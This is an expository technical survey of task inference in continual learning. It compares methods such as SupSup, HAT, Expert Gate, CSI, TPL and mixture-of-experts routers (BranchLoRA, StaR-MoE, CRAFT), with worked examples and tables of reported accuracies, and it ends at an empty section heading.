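Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, present SupSup, a method that leaves a network's random weights fixed and searches for a mask for each task that keeps only some of the connections. This works because a large network contains so many subnetworks that some perform well without training. The weights can be recreated from a random seed, so the method only has to store the masks. With ImageNet divided into 100 tasks of ten classes, SupSup reached 88.7% accuracy when given the task label and took up 101 MB, compared with 92.6% and 10,223 MB for a hundred separate networks.

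Another way to save space is to freeze a trained model and add a small adapter for each task. BatchE, which Wortsman and colleagues used for comparison, trains a full network on the first task. For each later task, it learns two short lists of numbers per layer, whose products rescale the frozen weights. On the same 100 tasks, BatchE added only about 0.2 MB per task to a 102 MB network, but its accuracy was lower, at 81.5%.

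| Design | Stored for each new task | What limits it | What the task label selects at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | A column and its side connections | Size grows with every task | The column that gives the answer |
| PackNet | A record of the weights the task added, and a head | Free weights run out | The weights to switch on, and the head |
| HAT | One mask value per unit, and a head | Free units run out | The units to switch on in every layer, and the head |
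| SupSup | A mask over the connections | Masks accumulate | The mask, and which classes the outputs stand for |
| Adapters | A small set of weights, usually with a head | Adapters accumulate slowly | The adapter and its head |

PackNet only has to store which task first used each weight, because each task uses its own weights and those of all earlier tasks. For a 537 MB network, this record takes 17 MB with one added task and 34 MB with three.

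### What the task label does

Besides selecting the weights, the task label rules out every other task's classes. If cats and dogs belong to different tasks, the network cannot label a photograph of a cat "dog", however high a score the part trained on dogs would have given that answer. Lesort and colleagues point out that the label provides the discrimination between tasks, so the network only has to learn to discriminate within each one.

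Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, measured accuracy with and without the task label. Without the label, they ran each image through every task's part of the network and chose the class with the highest score overall. The answer is then correct only if the highest score comes from the right task's part and belongs to the right class within it. Removing the label can therefore turn correct answers into wrong ones, but not the reverse. The last column shows the share of correct answers that remain correct without the label.

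| Final accuracy (%) | With task label | Without task label | Correct answers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks: HAT | 96.7 | 62.7 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks: SupSup | 96.6 | 62.4 | 65 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks: HAT | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks: SupSup | 87.9 | 44.6 | 51 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks: HAT | 85.0 | 25.6 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks: SupSup | 91.6 | 34.7 | 38 |

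Almost none of this loss is forgetting, since the parts for old tasks have not changed. Going from ten tasks to twenty makes it slightly easier to choose the right class within a task, because each task has fewer classes, but much harder to choose the right task.

DER++, a replay method, also averaged 84.0% with the task label on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, although its results varied widely between runs. Without the label it scored 53.7%, nearly 13 points above HAT. Unlike HAT, DER++ had 2,000 stored images it could use to compare old and new classes.

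### Two factors in every prediction

Kim and colleagues express the problem as a product. For class $j$ of task $k$ and an input $x$,

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k) \times P(\text{task } k \mid x).$$

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is task prediction.

The formula also applies to networks that never choose a task explicitly. The photograph of a cat from the first section had scores of 3 for cat, 1 for chicken, 4 for dog and 0.5 for duck. With one head for all four classes, softmax gives cat and chicken a combined 29%, which is the network's implicit probability for the first task. Within that task, cat has 88%. Multiplying the two gives 25%, the network's probability for "cat".

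Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the loss for within-task prediction is at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss for task prediction is at most $\delta$, the loss for the full class-incremental problem is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The proof also shows that the two losses add up exactly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the cat, the within-task loss is 0.13 and the task-prediction loss is 1.24, so about nine-tenths of the total of 1.37 comes from the choice of task.

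Both factors are necessary because neither loss can be negative, so if the total is at most $\eta$, each loss must be at most $\eta$. Excellent within-task prediction cannot make up for poor task prediction, since the product is never larger than its smaller factor.

The theorem is close to a restatement of the rules of probability, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how to predict the task well. It is useful because it separates two sources of error that a single accuracy figure combines.

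The formula also assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. Serrà and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first task is to tell birds from dogs and the second is to tell brown animals from black ones in the same photographs. A photograph of a brown dog belongs to both tasks, so no method could infer from it which question to answer, and the task label is still needed.

### The cost of a wrong choice

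Suppose a system classifies 95% of inputs correctly when it uses the right part, and it chooses the right part 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong choice always gives a wrong answer, its accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855,$$

or 85.5%. If it chooses correctly only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 57%. Perfect classification within tasks would then raise it by just 3 points, to 60%, while better task choice could raise it as far as 95%.

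Errors in choosing the task and errors in classifying within it need not be independent. An unusual photograph may be hard both to assign to a task and to classify within it. If accuracy within tasks is 95% and the right task is chosen 90% of the time, overall accuracy could be from 85% to 90%, depending on how much the errors overlap. If the right task is chosen 60% of the time, the range is 55% to 60%.

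In class-incremental learning, choosing the wrong part always gives a wrong answer, because that part has no output for the right class. In domain-incremental learning, every part has the same possible answers, so the wrong part can still be right. For example, there might be two possible answers, with the right part 95% accurate and the wrong part no better than guessing. A system that chooses the right part 60% of the time would then get 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of answers right.

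### Choosing the most confident part

The simplest way to infer the task is to run every part and trust the most confident one. In *Expert Gate*, Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars (2016) tested this on six datasets, training a separate network, or expert, for each. They compared it with joint training and with their own method, which uses a separate component to choose the expert.

| Accuracy (%) | Most confident expert | Expert Gate | Joint training |
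|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 40.4 | 60.4 | 59.5 |
| Birds | 43.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| Flowers | 69.2 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| Cars | 78.2 | 80.3 | 77.4 |
| Aircraft | 54.2 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Actions | 8.2 | 49.5 | 47.6 |
| Average | 48.7 | 67.3 | 66.5 |

Choosing the most confident expert lost 2 points on cars but 41 points on human actions. Such uneven losses would result if some experts were more confident than others regardless of the image.

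SupSup measures confidence by entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. It selects the part whose output has the lowest entropy. For the photograph of a cat, the right part gives cat 88% and chicken 12%, for an entropy of 0.37. The wrong part gives dog 97% and duck 3%, for an entropy of 0.13, so SupSup selects the wrong part.

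Running every mask separately would be slow with thousands of tasks. Wortsman and colleagues instead blend all the masks with equal weights, run the blended network once, and calculate how the entropy of its output would change if each mask had slightly more weight. They choose the mask that would lower the entropy fastest. A slower version discards half of the masks at each step, so it needs about 12 steps for 2,500 tasks.

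They also found that it helps to add output units that are never the right answer. Training lowers these units' scores on a task's own images. The scores should be higher on images from another task, so high scores are a sign that the mask is wrong.

On permuted MNIST, SupSup scored 94.9% after 250 tasks, inferring the task from a single image each time. Online EWC had scored 33.9% after only ten tasks. SupSup could also learn without task labels during training, by creating a new mask whenever no existing one stood out as a good match. But the tasks in permuted MNIST look so different from one another that choosing between them is unusually easy.

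Wortsman and colleagues used a batch of 128 images from the same task to make each choice when the tasks were digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees. Pooling images strengthens weak evidence. If each image pointed to the right one of two tasks 60% of the time, a majority vote among 128 independent images would be right about 99% of the time. But a deployed system can pool images only if it knows they come from the same task, which is itself a form of task information. Kim and colleagues report that iTAML, which also depends on such batches, scored only 33.5% on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 when it received one image at a time.

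SupSup also had trouble inferring the task from a single image on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. In Kim and colleagues' test, its one-step entropy rule gave 50.2% accuracy, compared with about 62% for choosing the highest score. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that task inference fails on harder problems when models are overconfident about the wrong task.

### Why the parts' confidences are not comparable

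Training the parts separately does not put their scores on the same scale. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a part that gives 13 to cat and 11 to chicken has the same loss as one that gives 3 and 1. If the system compares raw scores across parts, the first version will outscore most other parts, while the second may score below them, although both are equally good at their own task.

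Converting the scores to probabilities removes this arbitrary constant but not the other differences. Longer training or easier classes can spread the scores further apart. Doubling the scores of 3 and 1 raises the probability of cat from 88% to 98% without changing any answer within the task. The number of classes also matters, since the top class's probability is at least 50% with two classes but can be as low as 10% with ten. Each part also has to divide all of its probability among its own classes, even for an image that belongs to none of them.

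Kim and colleagues point out that even perfect recognition of each task would not be enough to choose the right part. Suppose the cat–chicken part has a top score of 2 on its own images and 1 on all others, while the dog–duck part has 10 on its own images and 5 on all others. Each part separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly, but a photograph of a cat gets 2 from the right part and 5 from the wrong one. Multiplying the dog–duck scores by 0.2 would fix this, but finding that factor requires examples from both tasks. Unlike task-recency bias, this mismatch arises between parts whose scores were never compared during training.

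### Choosing by reconstruction error

Expert Gate chooses an expert without using the experts' confidences. For each task, Aljundi and colleagues train an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on birds should rebuild features of birds more accurately than features of flowers. At test time, each autoencoder processes the image's features, and Expert Gate uses the expert whose autoencoder rebuilds them with the smallest error. Only that expert has to be loaded, which saves memory because an autoencoder takes up about 28 MB and an expert about 220 MB.

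The errors must also be on a common scale, so all the autoencoders receive features from the same pre-trained network, normalised with the same ImageNet averages. Aljundi and colleagues note that normalising each task with its own averages would make the errors impossible to compare.

On three datasets (scenes, birds and flowers), the gate chose the right expert for 99.2% of test images, and average accuracy was 68.6%, almost the same as joint training's 68.9%. On all six datasets, the gate chose correctly 97.6% of the time. A classifier trained on data from all six tasks at once reached 97.8%, so training the autoencoders separately lowered accuracy in choosing the expert by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between classes of the same task.

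These tasks, however, are whole datasets with little in common, although some photographs of scenes contain people and could also belong to the actions task. The method does much worse when the tasks look alike. Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of only 43.2% on Split MNIST. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild the strokes of a 0 and a 1 can probably rebuild those of a 7 quite well too.

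The method stores no old images, and each autoencoder stays fixed after its task, so later training cannot overwrite it. A single router trained on one task after another can forget earlier tasks.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Each part of a network could also learn to recognise when an image does not belong to its task. This is out-of-distribution detection, which was developed for a different problem, where classifiers in use encounter kinds of input they were never trained on.

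Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 connects it to task prediction. In one direction, a good task predictor provides good detectors, because its probability for each task can serve as that task's detector. In the other direction, the system can divide each detector's probability by the sum of all of them. If the detectors' losses are $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$ and the input belongs to task $k_0$, the loss for task prediction is at most

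$$e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right).$$

The bound approaches zero as the detectors become perfect, but the sum has a term for every task, so small errors accumulate, and detectors that are adequate for a short sequence can fail on a long one. Suppose the right detector gives an image a probability of 90% and each of the others gives it 10%. With two tasks, the right detector's share of the total is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1)$, or 90%. With ten tasks, it is $0.9/(0.9 + 9 \times 0.1)$, or 50%, and with twenty it is 32%.

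To test the theory, Kim and colleagues combined HAT and SupSup with two existing detection methods, ODIN and CSI. ODIN adjusts a trained network's inputs and outputs at test time. CSI changes the training. It pulls together the features of images from the same class, pushes different classes apart, and treats copies of an image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as separate classes. AUROC here measures how well a part's scores distinguish images from its own task from those of other tasks.

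| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks (%) | AUROC | Accuracy with task label | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 77.7 | 84.0 | 41.1 |
| HAT with ODIN | 77.8 | – | 41.2 |
| HAT with CSI | 84.5 | 92.0 | 63.3 |
| SupSup | 79.2 | 87.9 | 44.6 |
| SupSup with ODIN | 80.6 | – | 46.7 |
| SupSup with CSI | 86.8 | 93.0 | 65.1 |

CSI added 22 points to HAT's accuracy without storing any old images, mostly by improving the choice of task. Classification within tasks also improved, from 84.0% to 92.0%, but that alone would have brought overall accuracy to only 45% if the share of correct answers that stay correct without the task label had remained at 49%.

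CSI may help because it forces each part to learn more about its classes than its own task requires. A network that tells white cats from black cats by colour has learned nothing that would help it reject a white dog. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a network that learns only some of its classes' features may lack the ones it needs to reject other inputs.

AUROC does not measure whether the parts' scores are comparable. In the same experiments, Learning without Forgetting had a higher AUROC than DER++ (88.3% against 86.0%) but lower accuracy without the task label (45.3% against 53.7%). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the method's strong bias towards recent tasks. Adding ODIN to Learning without Forgetting lowered its AUROC slightly but raised its accuracy to 51.8%, because rescaling the outputs happened to correct some of the bias.

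They also fitted a scale and a constant for each task, much as Wu and colleagues did for new classes, using up to 2,000 stored images. This raised HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2% on the ten tasks from CIFAR-100, and from 45.7% to 51.7% on five tasks from Tiny-ImageNet. SupSup with CSI gained less than half a percentage point on both.

Stored images can also serve as examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) describes one such method, MORE, which trains each task's part of the network to detect unfamiliar inputs and protects that part with HAT's masks. This training is uneven, because the part for the third task can learn from stored images of the first two, but the part for the first task never trains on images from the third.

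### Comparing each task with its rivals

A detector measures how typical an image is of one task, but it is better to compare this with how typical the image is of the other tasks. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, give an example with two bell curves centred on 0. The curve for the task in question is wide, with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for the other tasks is narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A detector would accept a value of 0 with the greatest confidence, because 0 is the most typical value for the wide curve. But the narrow curve is ten times as high at that point, so the value more probably comes from the other tasks. A value of 1 is less typical of the wide curve but almost impossible under the narrow one.

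Their method, TPL, therefore uses the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{t^c}(x)},$$

where $p_t$ describes the inputs of task $t$ and $p_{t^c}$ those of all the other tasks learned so far. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, shows that no other test separates two known distributions better. General out-of-distribution detection cannot use this ratio directly, because the set of things a system has never seen has no known distribution. In continual learning, the alternatives are the other tasks, and a small store of old images provides a sample of them.

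TPL estimates both quantities from the network's features instead of the raw pixels, which are too numerous to model directly:

1. It measures how close the image is to the nearest class centre of the task, allowing for how widely the features vary in each direction. A short distance counts in favour of the task.
2. It measures the distance from the image to its near neighbours among the stored images of other tasks. A short distance counts against the task.
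3. It combines the result with the highest score that the task's part gives to any of its classes, after rescaling the measurements with averages from the task's own training data.
4. A softmax over all the tasks turns these totals into task probabilities, which TPL multiplies by the probabilities within each task.

Each part also trains with an extra class, "other", which contains stored images from earlier tasks. TPL adds one set of adapters, shared by all tasks, to a frozen, pre-trained vision transformer and uses HAT's masks to protect what each task has learned in the adapters.

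Lin and colleagues tested the method on five sequences from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the others. They removed 389 ImageNet classes that resembled the test classes from the pre-training data, so that the network would not learn the test classes in advance. The table shows average final accuracy without the task label.

| Average of five sequences (%) | Pre-trained | Trained from random weights |
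|---|---|---|
| HAT, highest score | 63.6 | 39.5 |
| MORE | 71.6 | 51.2 |
| TPL | 76.2 | 57.5 |
| Joint training | 81.3 | – |

With pre-training, TPL finished 5 points below joint training. HAT reached 71.3% with only the likelihood ratio added and 68.7% with only the highest raw score added, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Halving the stored images lowered TPL's accuracy by less than a point, to 75.6%. The store can be small because it is used mainly to locate the other tasks' features, while the masks prevent forgetting.

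Pre-training mattered even more than how the task was chosen. It added 24 points to HAT and 19 to TPL, whereas replacing HAT's highest-score rule with TPL added 18 points without pre-training and 13 with it. Good general features make it easier to recognise an image's task as well as its class.

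## How task-inference modules forget

Expert Gate uses a fixed autoencoder for each task, but many newer systems train a single router, which selects the part of the network that will process an input based on the input's features. Because the router usually learns its own weights from the same stream of tasks as the rest of the system, it can forget which part suits an old input, even if that part is unchanged.

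### Tasks as classes

A router that scores each task and picks the one with the highest score is a classifier whose classes are the tasks. It gets no task label at test time, and it is trained on one class at a time. This is the most extreme form of class-incremental learning, with a single class in each stage.

If the first task is cats and chickens and the second is dogs and ducks, the router should output "task 1" for every image in the first stage and "task 2" for every image in the second. It can therefore succeed in the second stage by always outputting "task 2", and the same gradient that causes task-recency bias pushes it toward doing so.

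An ordinary classifier learns to distinguish the classes within each task, but a router has only one class per task. With ten tasks, all 45 pairs of the router's classes come from different training stages, compared with 40 of the 45 pairs of digits in Split MNIST.

As with other single-class tasks, the router learns nothing useful for a penalty to protect. If it has only one output during the first stage, softmax gives that output a probability of 1 whatever the weights are. The gradient is always zero, so EWC assigns zero importance to every router weight. If all the outputs exist from the start, the router learns to predict "task 1" for every input, and EWC can preserve only that constant prediction.

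*Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (Zheng, Mao and Ho, 2026) tests a router of this kind. The system recognises 27 human activities from the way a moving body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. It learns in four rooms, one after another, with the same activities in each, so the setting is domain-incremental. The feature extractor trains in the first room and then stays frozen. Each room gets its own specialist network, which also stays frozen after training, and the router picks one specialist for each input. The table shows how often the router picked the right specialist after the fourth room, for different amounts of replayed old data.

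| Share of old data kept for the router | Routing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.00 |
| 1% | 91.86 |
| 5% | 98.05 |
| 25% | 99.32 |

Without replay, the router's choices were strongly biased towards the newest room. A router that always names the same one of four equally common rooms is right 25% of the time. All four specialists were intact, but a specialist is little help if the router no longer chooses it. A single network retrained in each room scored about 3.7% on the earlier rooms, which is chance level for 27 activities. If the router always chose the newest specialist, and that specialist did equally badly outside its own room, the system without replay would get $0.25 \times 88.4\% + 0.75 \times 3.7\%$, or about 25%, of activities right.

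With the right specialist for every room, accuracy averaged 91.3% on validation data. The complete system scored only 81.7% on the test set, although a router that is wrong 2% of the time should lower accuracy by at most 2 points. The specialists, the router or both probably did worse on the test data than during training. Running all four specialists and combining their outputs scored 87.7% on the same test set but took four times the computation.

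### From a shared router to learned keys

Some systems blend several experts for each input instead of choosing one per task. In recent models that handle both images and text, the experts are often LoRA adapters, each of which adds the product of two thin tables of weights, $A$ and $B$, to a frozen layer. With $N$ experts, the layer's output for input $x$ is

$$h = W_0x + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i(x)\,B_iA_ix, \qquad \omega(x) = \text{softmax}(W_Gx),$$

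where $W_0$ holds the frozen weights and $W_G$ the router's. This router needs no task labels in training. It learns from the ordinary loss, which falls when helpful experts get more weight. But that loss still comes only from the current task's examples.

In *Enhancing Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with BranchLoRA*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to fix MoELoRA, a mixture of this kind with eight experts and one router for all tasks. They argue that continual updates fit the router to the latest task and make it forget the assignments that suited earlier ones. They tested on CoIN, a benchmark in which a model learns eight datasets in turn, including science questions, ImageNet classification and questions about text in images.

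They found that the experts' $A$ tables had become very similar while the $B$ tables remained distinct, so they gave all the experts a single shared $A$. They also limited each input to two experts and, after each task, froze the experts that task had used most. To stop the router from favouring the latest task, they gave every task its own router.

Separate routers need a task label at test time. To replace it, BranchLoRA learns two keys for each task, one for images and one for text. A key $k$ is a vector trained to point in the same direction as the embeddings $e_j$ of the task's examples, which are lists of numbers that describe them. Its loss is

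$$\sum_j \left(1 - \cos(e_j, k)\right).$$

At test time, the system uses the router whose keys are most similar to the input. The loss is lowest when a key $k$ points in the direction of $\sum_j e_j / \lVert e_j \rVert$, so a fully trained key amounts to the average of the task's embeddings, each scaled to a length of 1. Later tasks don't require changing it, but training also never compares it with the other keys.

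The table adds the changes one at a time. The last column is the average difference between a task's final accuracy and its accuracy just after training on it.

| Design | Final accuracy (%) | Change since learning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MoELoRA | 37.1 | −25.9 |
| Shared $A$ | 38.2 | −25.3 |
| Two experts per input | 40.0 | −23.8 |
| Most-used experts frozen | 42.2 | −22.4 |
| Separate routers and keys | 44.2 | −21.0 |

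The keys selected the right task 95.8% of the time on average, but separate routers and keys added only 2 points of accuracy, and most of the forgetting remained. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 96.5% to 24.6%. Wrong task choices cannot explain most of that 72-point drop. An average error of 4.2% over eight tasks adds up to 34 points, so even if all the errors had fallen on ImageNet, they would account for less than half of the drop.

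A more likely cause is the shared table $A$, which trains on every task. An expert's output is $BAx$, so it changes when $A$ changes, even if $B$ is frozen. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 2, the expert doubles its input. If a later task raises $A$ to 1.5, the expert triples it. The layer that connects the image encoder to the language model also kept training.

### Measuring routing drift

Routing drift is a change in how a router handles old inputs after training on later tasks. Hou and colleagues measured it in a MoELoRA model with six experts, trained on a sequence of seven question-answering tasks. They recorded the weights the router gave the experts for a fixed set of inputs, first just after the model had learned the task and again at the end of the sequence. They compared the two sets of weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the weights are identical, and averaged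 it over inputs and layers. MoELoRA drifted substantially more than their method and ended with lower accuracy on old tasks. The drift may not have caused the lower accuracy, because their method also protects the experts.

Their method has no separate router. It weights each expert by how strongly the expert's own $A$ table responds to the input:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\lVert A_i x\rVert^2, \qquad \omega(x) = \text{softmax}(s(x)),$$

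where $r$ is the number of rows in $A_i$. Routing and experts then change together. This raised average final accuracy from 43.4% to 46.3% and reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 6.6 to 4.2 points. Adding a penalty on changes to the parts of $A$ and $B$ that old tasks had used most brought accuracy to 48.5% and the loss down to 2.2 points. Protecting $A$ also stabilises the routing, since the routing depends on it. The comparison used one random seed, and task order mattered a great deal. With the tasks reversed, MoELoRA's accuracy dropped to 28.8%, while the full method reached 46.7%.

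An expert whose $A$ table has larger weights responds more strongly to every input, so the responses may not be comparable across experts. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration of this signal needs further study.

Routing can also drift when a system adds an expert, even if none of the old parameters change. Suppose two existing experts score 2 and 1 on an old input, which gives them softmax weights of 73% and 27%. If a new expert scores 2.5 on the same input, it gets 55% of the weight, and the others drop to 33% and 12%. If the system uses only the two highest-scoring experts, the new one gets 62%, even though it never trained on that input.

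In *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in SEMA, an earlier method that adds adapters as experts to a pre-trained vision transformer when it detects a shift in the data. Their heat maps show that SEMA used later experts for images from earlier tasks, even though the old experts were frozen.

Their own method, StaR-MoE, adds an expert to each of the last six layers for every new task. For each old class and layer, it stores the average routing weights and the mean and variance of the router's inputs. During later tasks, it draws artificial inputs from these statistics and penalises the router for treating them differently from before, with a target weight of zero for any newer expert. In the example above, the old experts together keep 45% of the weight, so the penalty is $-\log(0.45) \approx 0.79$.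 The penalty falls to zero if they regain all the weight.

On its own, this routing penalty could make the router less likely to use new experts, even for new classes. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second term that penalises experts receiving more than an average share of the current task's inputs.

| Final accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 75.2 | 57.9 |
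| Limit on overused experts only | 76.2 | 59.1 |
| Routing penalty only | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| Both | 79.4 | 61.8 |

The old experts were frozen in all four versions, so the 3.4 and 1.8 points gained from the routing penalty alone did not come from protecting their weights. But the penalty also affects how the new experts train, so these gains do not isolate the damage done by drift.

Guo and colleagues also prove that if the total routing penalty over $N$ old classes is at most $\xi$, the total drift is at most $\sqrt{2N\xi}$. With 100 old classes and a penalty of 0.5, the average drift per class is at most 0.1, on a scale where a complete change of experts counts as 2. The guarantee covers the artificial inputs, so its value depends on how closely they resemble real ones. It may weaken in deeper layers, because their inputs depend on the experts chosen earlier. If that earlier routing changes,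 the stored statistics go out of date.

Drift may also vary between layers. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how a mixture of eight experts divided its weight on different tasks. In the first layer, the division was nearly even for every task. Around the middle of the network, one expert got 22.5% of the weight on science questions, and in a deeper layer another got 24.2% on a later task. Xie and colleagues conclude that drift grows with depth.

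That conclusion is an inference, because these figures compare different tasks rather than the same inputs before and after later training. Specialisation did not grow steadily with depth, since the most-used expert's share on science questions was lower in the deeper layer, at 14.8%.

### An expert that forgot, or one no longer chosen

Accuracy on an old task can fall because its experts have changed or because the router no longer selects them. Xie and colleagues separated these two causes by saving the router and the experts after each CoIN task, then pairing routers with experts saved at different times.

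| Combination tested on the first task | What a loss of accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Original experts, later router | Routing drift alone |
| Later experts, router retrained on the first task | Changes to the experts that better routing cannot undo |
| Later experts, later router | Both together |

Using later routers with the original experts lowered accuracy on the first task by 0.8 to 2.1 points, while MoELoRA lost 11.9 points on that task over the full sequence. Xie and colleagues do not say whether the later routers came from MoELoRA or from their own, more stable method. If they came from MoELoRA, routing drift alone accounts for less than a fifth of its loss.

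Retraining the router on the first task's data did not restore the original accuracy when the experts came from later stages, so the experts must have changed. Accuracy dropped most sharply after the second and fifth tasks.

However, an expert's answer format can change without the expert losing what it learned. The first task, ScienceQA, requires capital-letter answers such as "A", while the second and fifth tasks mostly use lower-case answers. After the second task, letter case alone caused a 70.6% error rate on ScienceQA. Accuracy rebounded after the third task, ImageNet, whose labels often begin with a capital letter. In another task order, MoELoRA scored 0% on ScienceQA, although 72.5% of its answers were correct in content. These failures resemble the spurious forgetting described earlier.

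Routing drift can also damage the experts, because the router controls which experts a new task overwrites. For a given error at the layer's output, the gradient for $B_i$ is proportional to the expert's routing weight $\omega_i(x)$. An expert with a weight of 0.3 gets 30% of the update it would get with a weight of 1, and an expert with a weight of zero gets none.

This might explain why stabilising the router had a larger effect than the swap test suggests. Xie and colleagues' routing component alone raised final accuracy on ScienceQA from 62.0% to 71.4%. But they took the lower figure from an earlier publication instead of running MoELoRA again, so differences in training could have contributed to the gain. Their full method beat the published MoELoRA results on CoIN by 16 points, but it led by 2.2 points on TriGap, a ten-task benchmark where they ran both methods under the same conditions.

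The routing component relies on the fact that changing a linear router's weights by $\Delta W$ changes the scores of an old input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. If the old inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, changing the weight on the second coordinate leaves their scores alone but can change how the router handles a new input such as $(1, 1)$. The method records the main directions of all the router's inputs and leaves updates in the remaining directions unchanged, since these barely affect old inputs. It also allows updates in the main directions, so the argument that old routing stays intact covers only part of the change. The method scales these updates by each direction's strength relative to that of its neighbours. For the strongest direction, the scaling factor is 1, so the update is not reduced.

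*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite failure, in which the system makes the right choice but the expert has forgotten. CRAFT keeps a language model frozen and learns small edits to its internal representations. Similar tasks share an edit, and each task also has a small private one. Over a sequence of 15 tasks, the score on Python code completion fell from 42.9% to 19.3%. It fell only when another task joined the same shared edit and otherwise stayed the same. CRAFT refitted its task classifiers after every task, so a loss caused by wrong task choices would have no reason to follow this pattern.

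### Ways to stop a router forgetting

Giving each task its own part largely replaces one forgetting problem with another when the router is trained on one task at a time without old data. In the Wi-Fi experiment, such a router's accuracy dropped to 25%. But the new problem can be much easier to solve. The Wi-Fi router only had to recognise the room, not the activity, and replaying 1% of the old data raised its accuracy to 92%. The specialists needed no replay. This approach requires keeping data from every room, and at a fixed percentage per room, the stored data grows without limit as rooms are added.

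CRAFT goes further and retrains its task classifiers from scratch after every task, using stored prompts from all the tasks so far, so this component is no longer trained sequentially. The table shows results on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks that include classification, summarisation, code and reasoning. The last column shows the average drop in performance on each task since the model learned it.

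| How the system selects edits at test time | Right shared edit selected | Final score (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task known | – | 39.5 | 2.4 |
| Refitted classifiers | 8 of 8 tasks | 39.5 | 2.4 |
| Task known, shared edit only | – | 33.8 | 7.1 |
| Average of all shared edits | – | 32.4 | 12.4 |
| Shared edit with the lowest perplexity | 3 of 8 tasks | 25.6 | 15.5 |

The refitted classifiers matched a perfect router. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so choosing the edit with the lowest perplexity is a way of trusting the most confident part. This rule picked the same edit for every task. The last two methods also lacked the private edits, so the fair comparison for them is 33.8%.

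CRAFT's perfect score on eight tasks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the tasks differ greatly in content and format, and CRAFT pools several test prompts known to come from the same task, as SupSup does with batches of images. CRAFT also has to keep old prompts, recompute their features whenever a shared edit changes, and run each test prompt through the model once for every shared edit.

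StaR-MoE stores means and variances instead of the original inputs. These come to about 9,200 numbers per class, roughly a sixteenth of the numbers in one 224-by-224 colour image. Storage still grows with the number of classes, and because the router continues to train, the penalty limits its forgetting but cannot rule it out.

A system can also do without a trained router by comparing each input's features with a stored average for each task and choosing the nearest. If the encoder that produces the features is frozen, neither the averages nor the features of old inputs change, so this step cannot forget. It can still choose the wrong task if the tasks' features overlap. Suppose the features of two tasks follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the nearer average is right 98% of the time if the averages are four units apart, but only 69% of the time if they are one unit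 apart.

One average can also describe a varied task badly. Suppose a feature is 0 for cats, 10 for chickens, 7 for dogs and 9 for ducks. The average is 5 for the task with cats and chickens and 8 for the task with dogs and ducks, so a chicken is closer to the wrong task's average. Storing each task's standard deviation, 5 for the first and 1 for the second, doesn't fully fix this. The two bell curves are almost equally high at 10, but the wrong task's curve is still slightly higher. Storing an average for each class would solve the problem here, but it would take more storage.

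HiDe-LLaVA, which Xie and colleagues tested, selects task-specific adapters by comparing each input with stored image and text anchors. On CoIN, it lost an average of 6.4 points on earlier tasks, compared with 19.0 for MoELoRA. On the last task of TriGap, which asks questions about simple computer-generated scenes, it scored only 23.0%, compared with 20.4% for the model before any training and 67.0% for MoELoRA. No later task could have caused forgetting, so HiDe-LLaVA must have selected the wrong adapters or failed to learn the task properly. It also merges the adapters of all tasks in its lower layers, which may have contributed to the low score.

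LLaVA-CMoE, also in Xie and colleagues' comparison, uses a reconstruction model for each task to choose among task-specific routers. This approach has the same strengths and weaknesses as Expert Gate's autoencoders.

All these fixed descriptions depend on an encoder that also works for later tasks. The Wi-Fi system trained its encoder only in the first room. In the fourth room, the new specialist reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a network that retrained all its layers there and forgot the other three rooms. Updating the encoder could recover some of that accuracy, but the stored descriptions of earlier tasks would no longer match its output.

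## What supplies the two missing abilities

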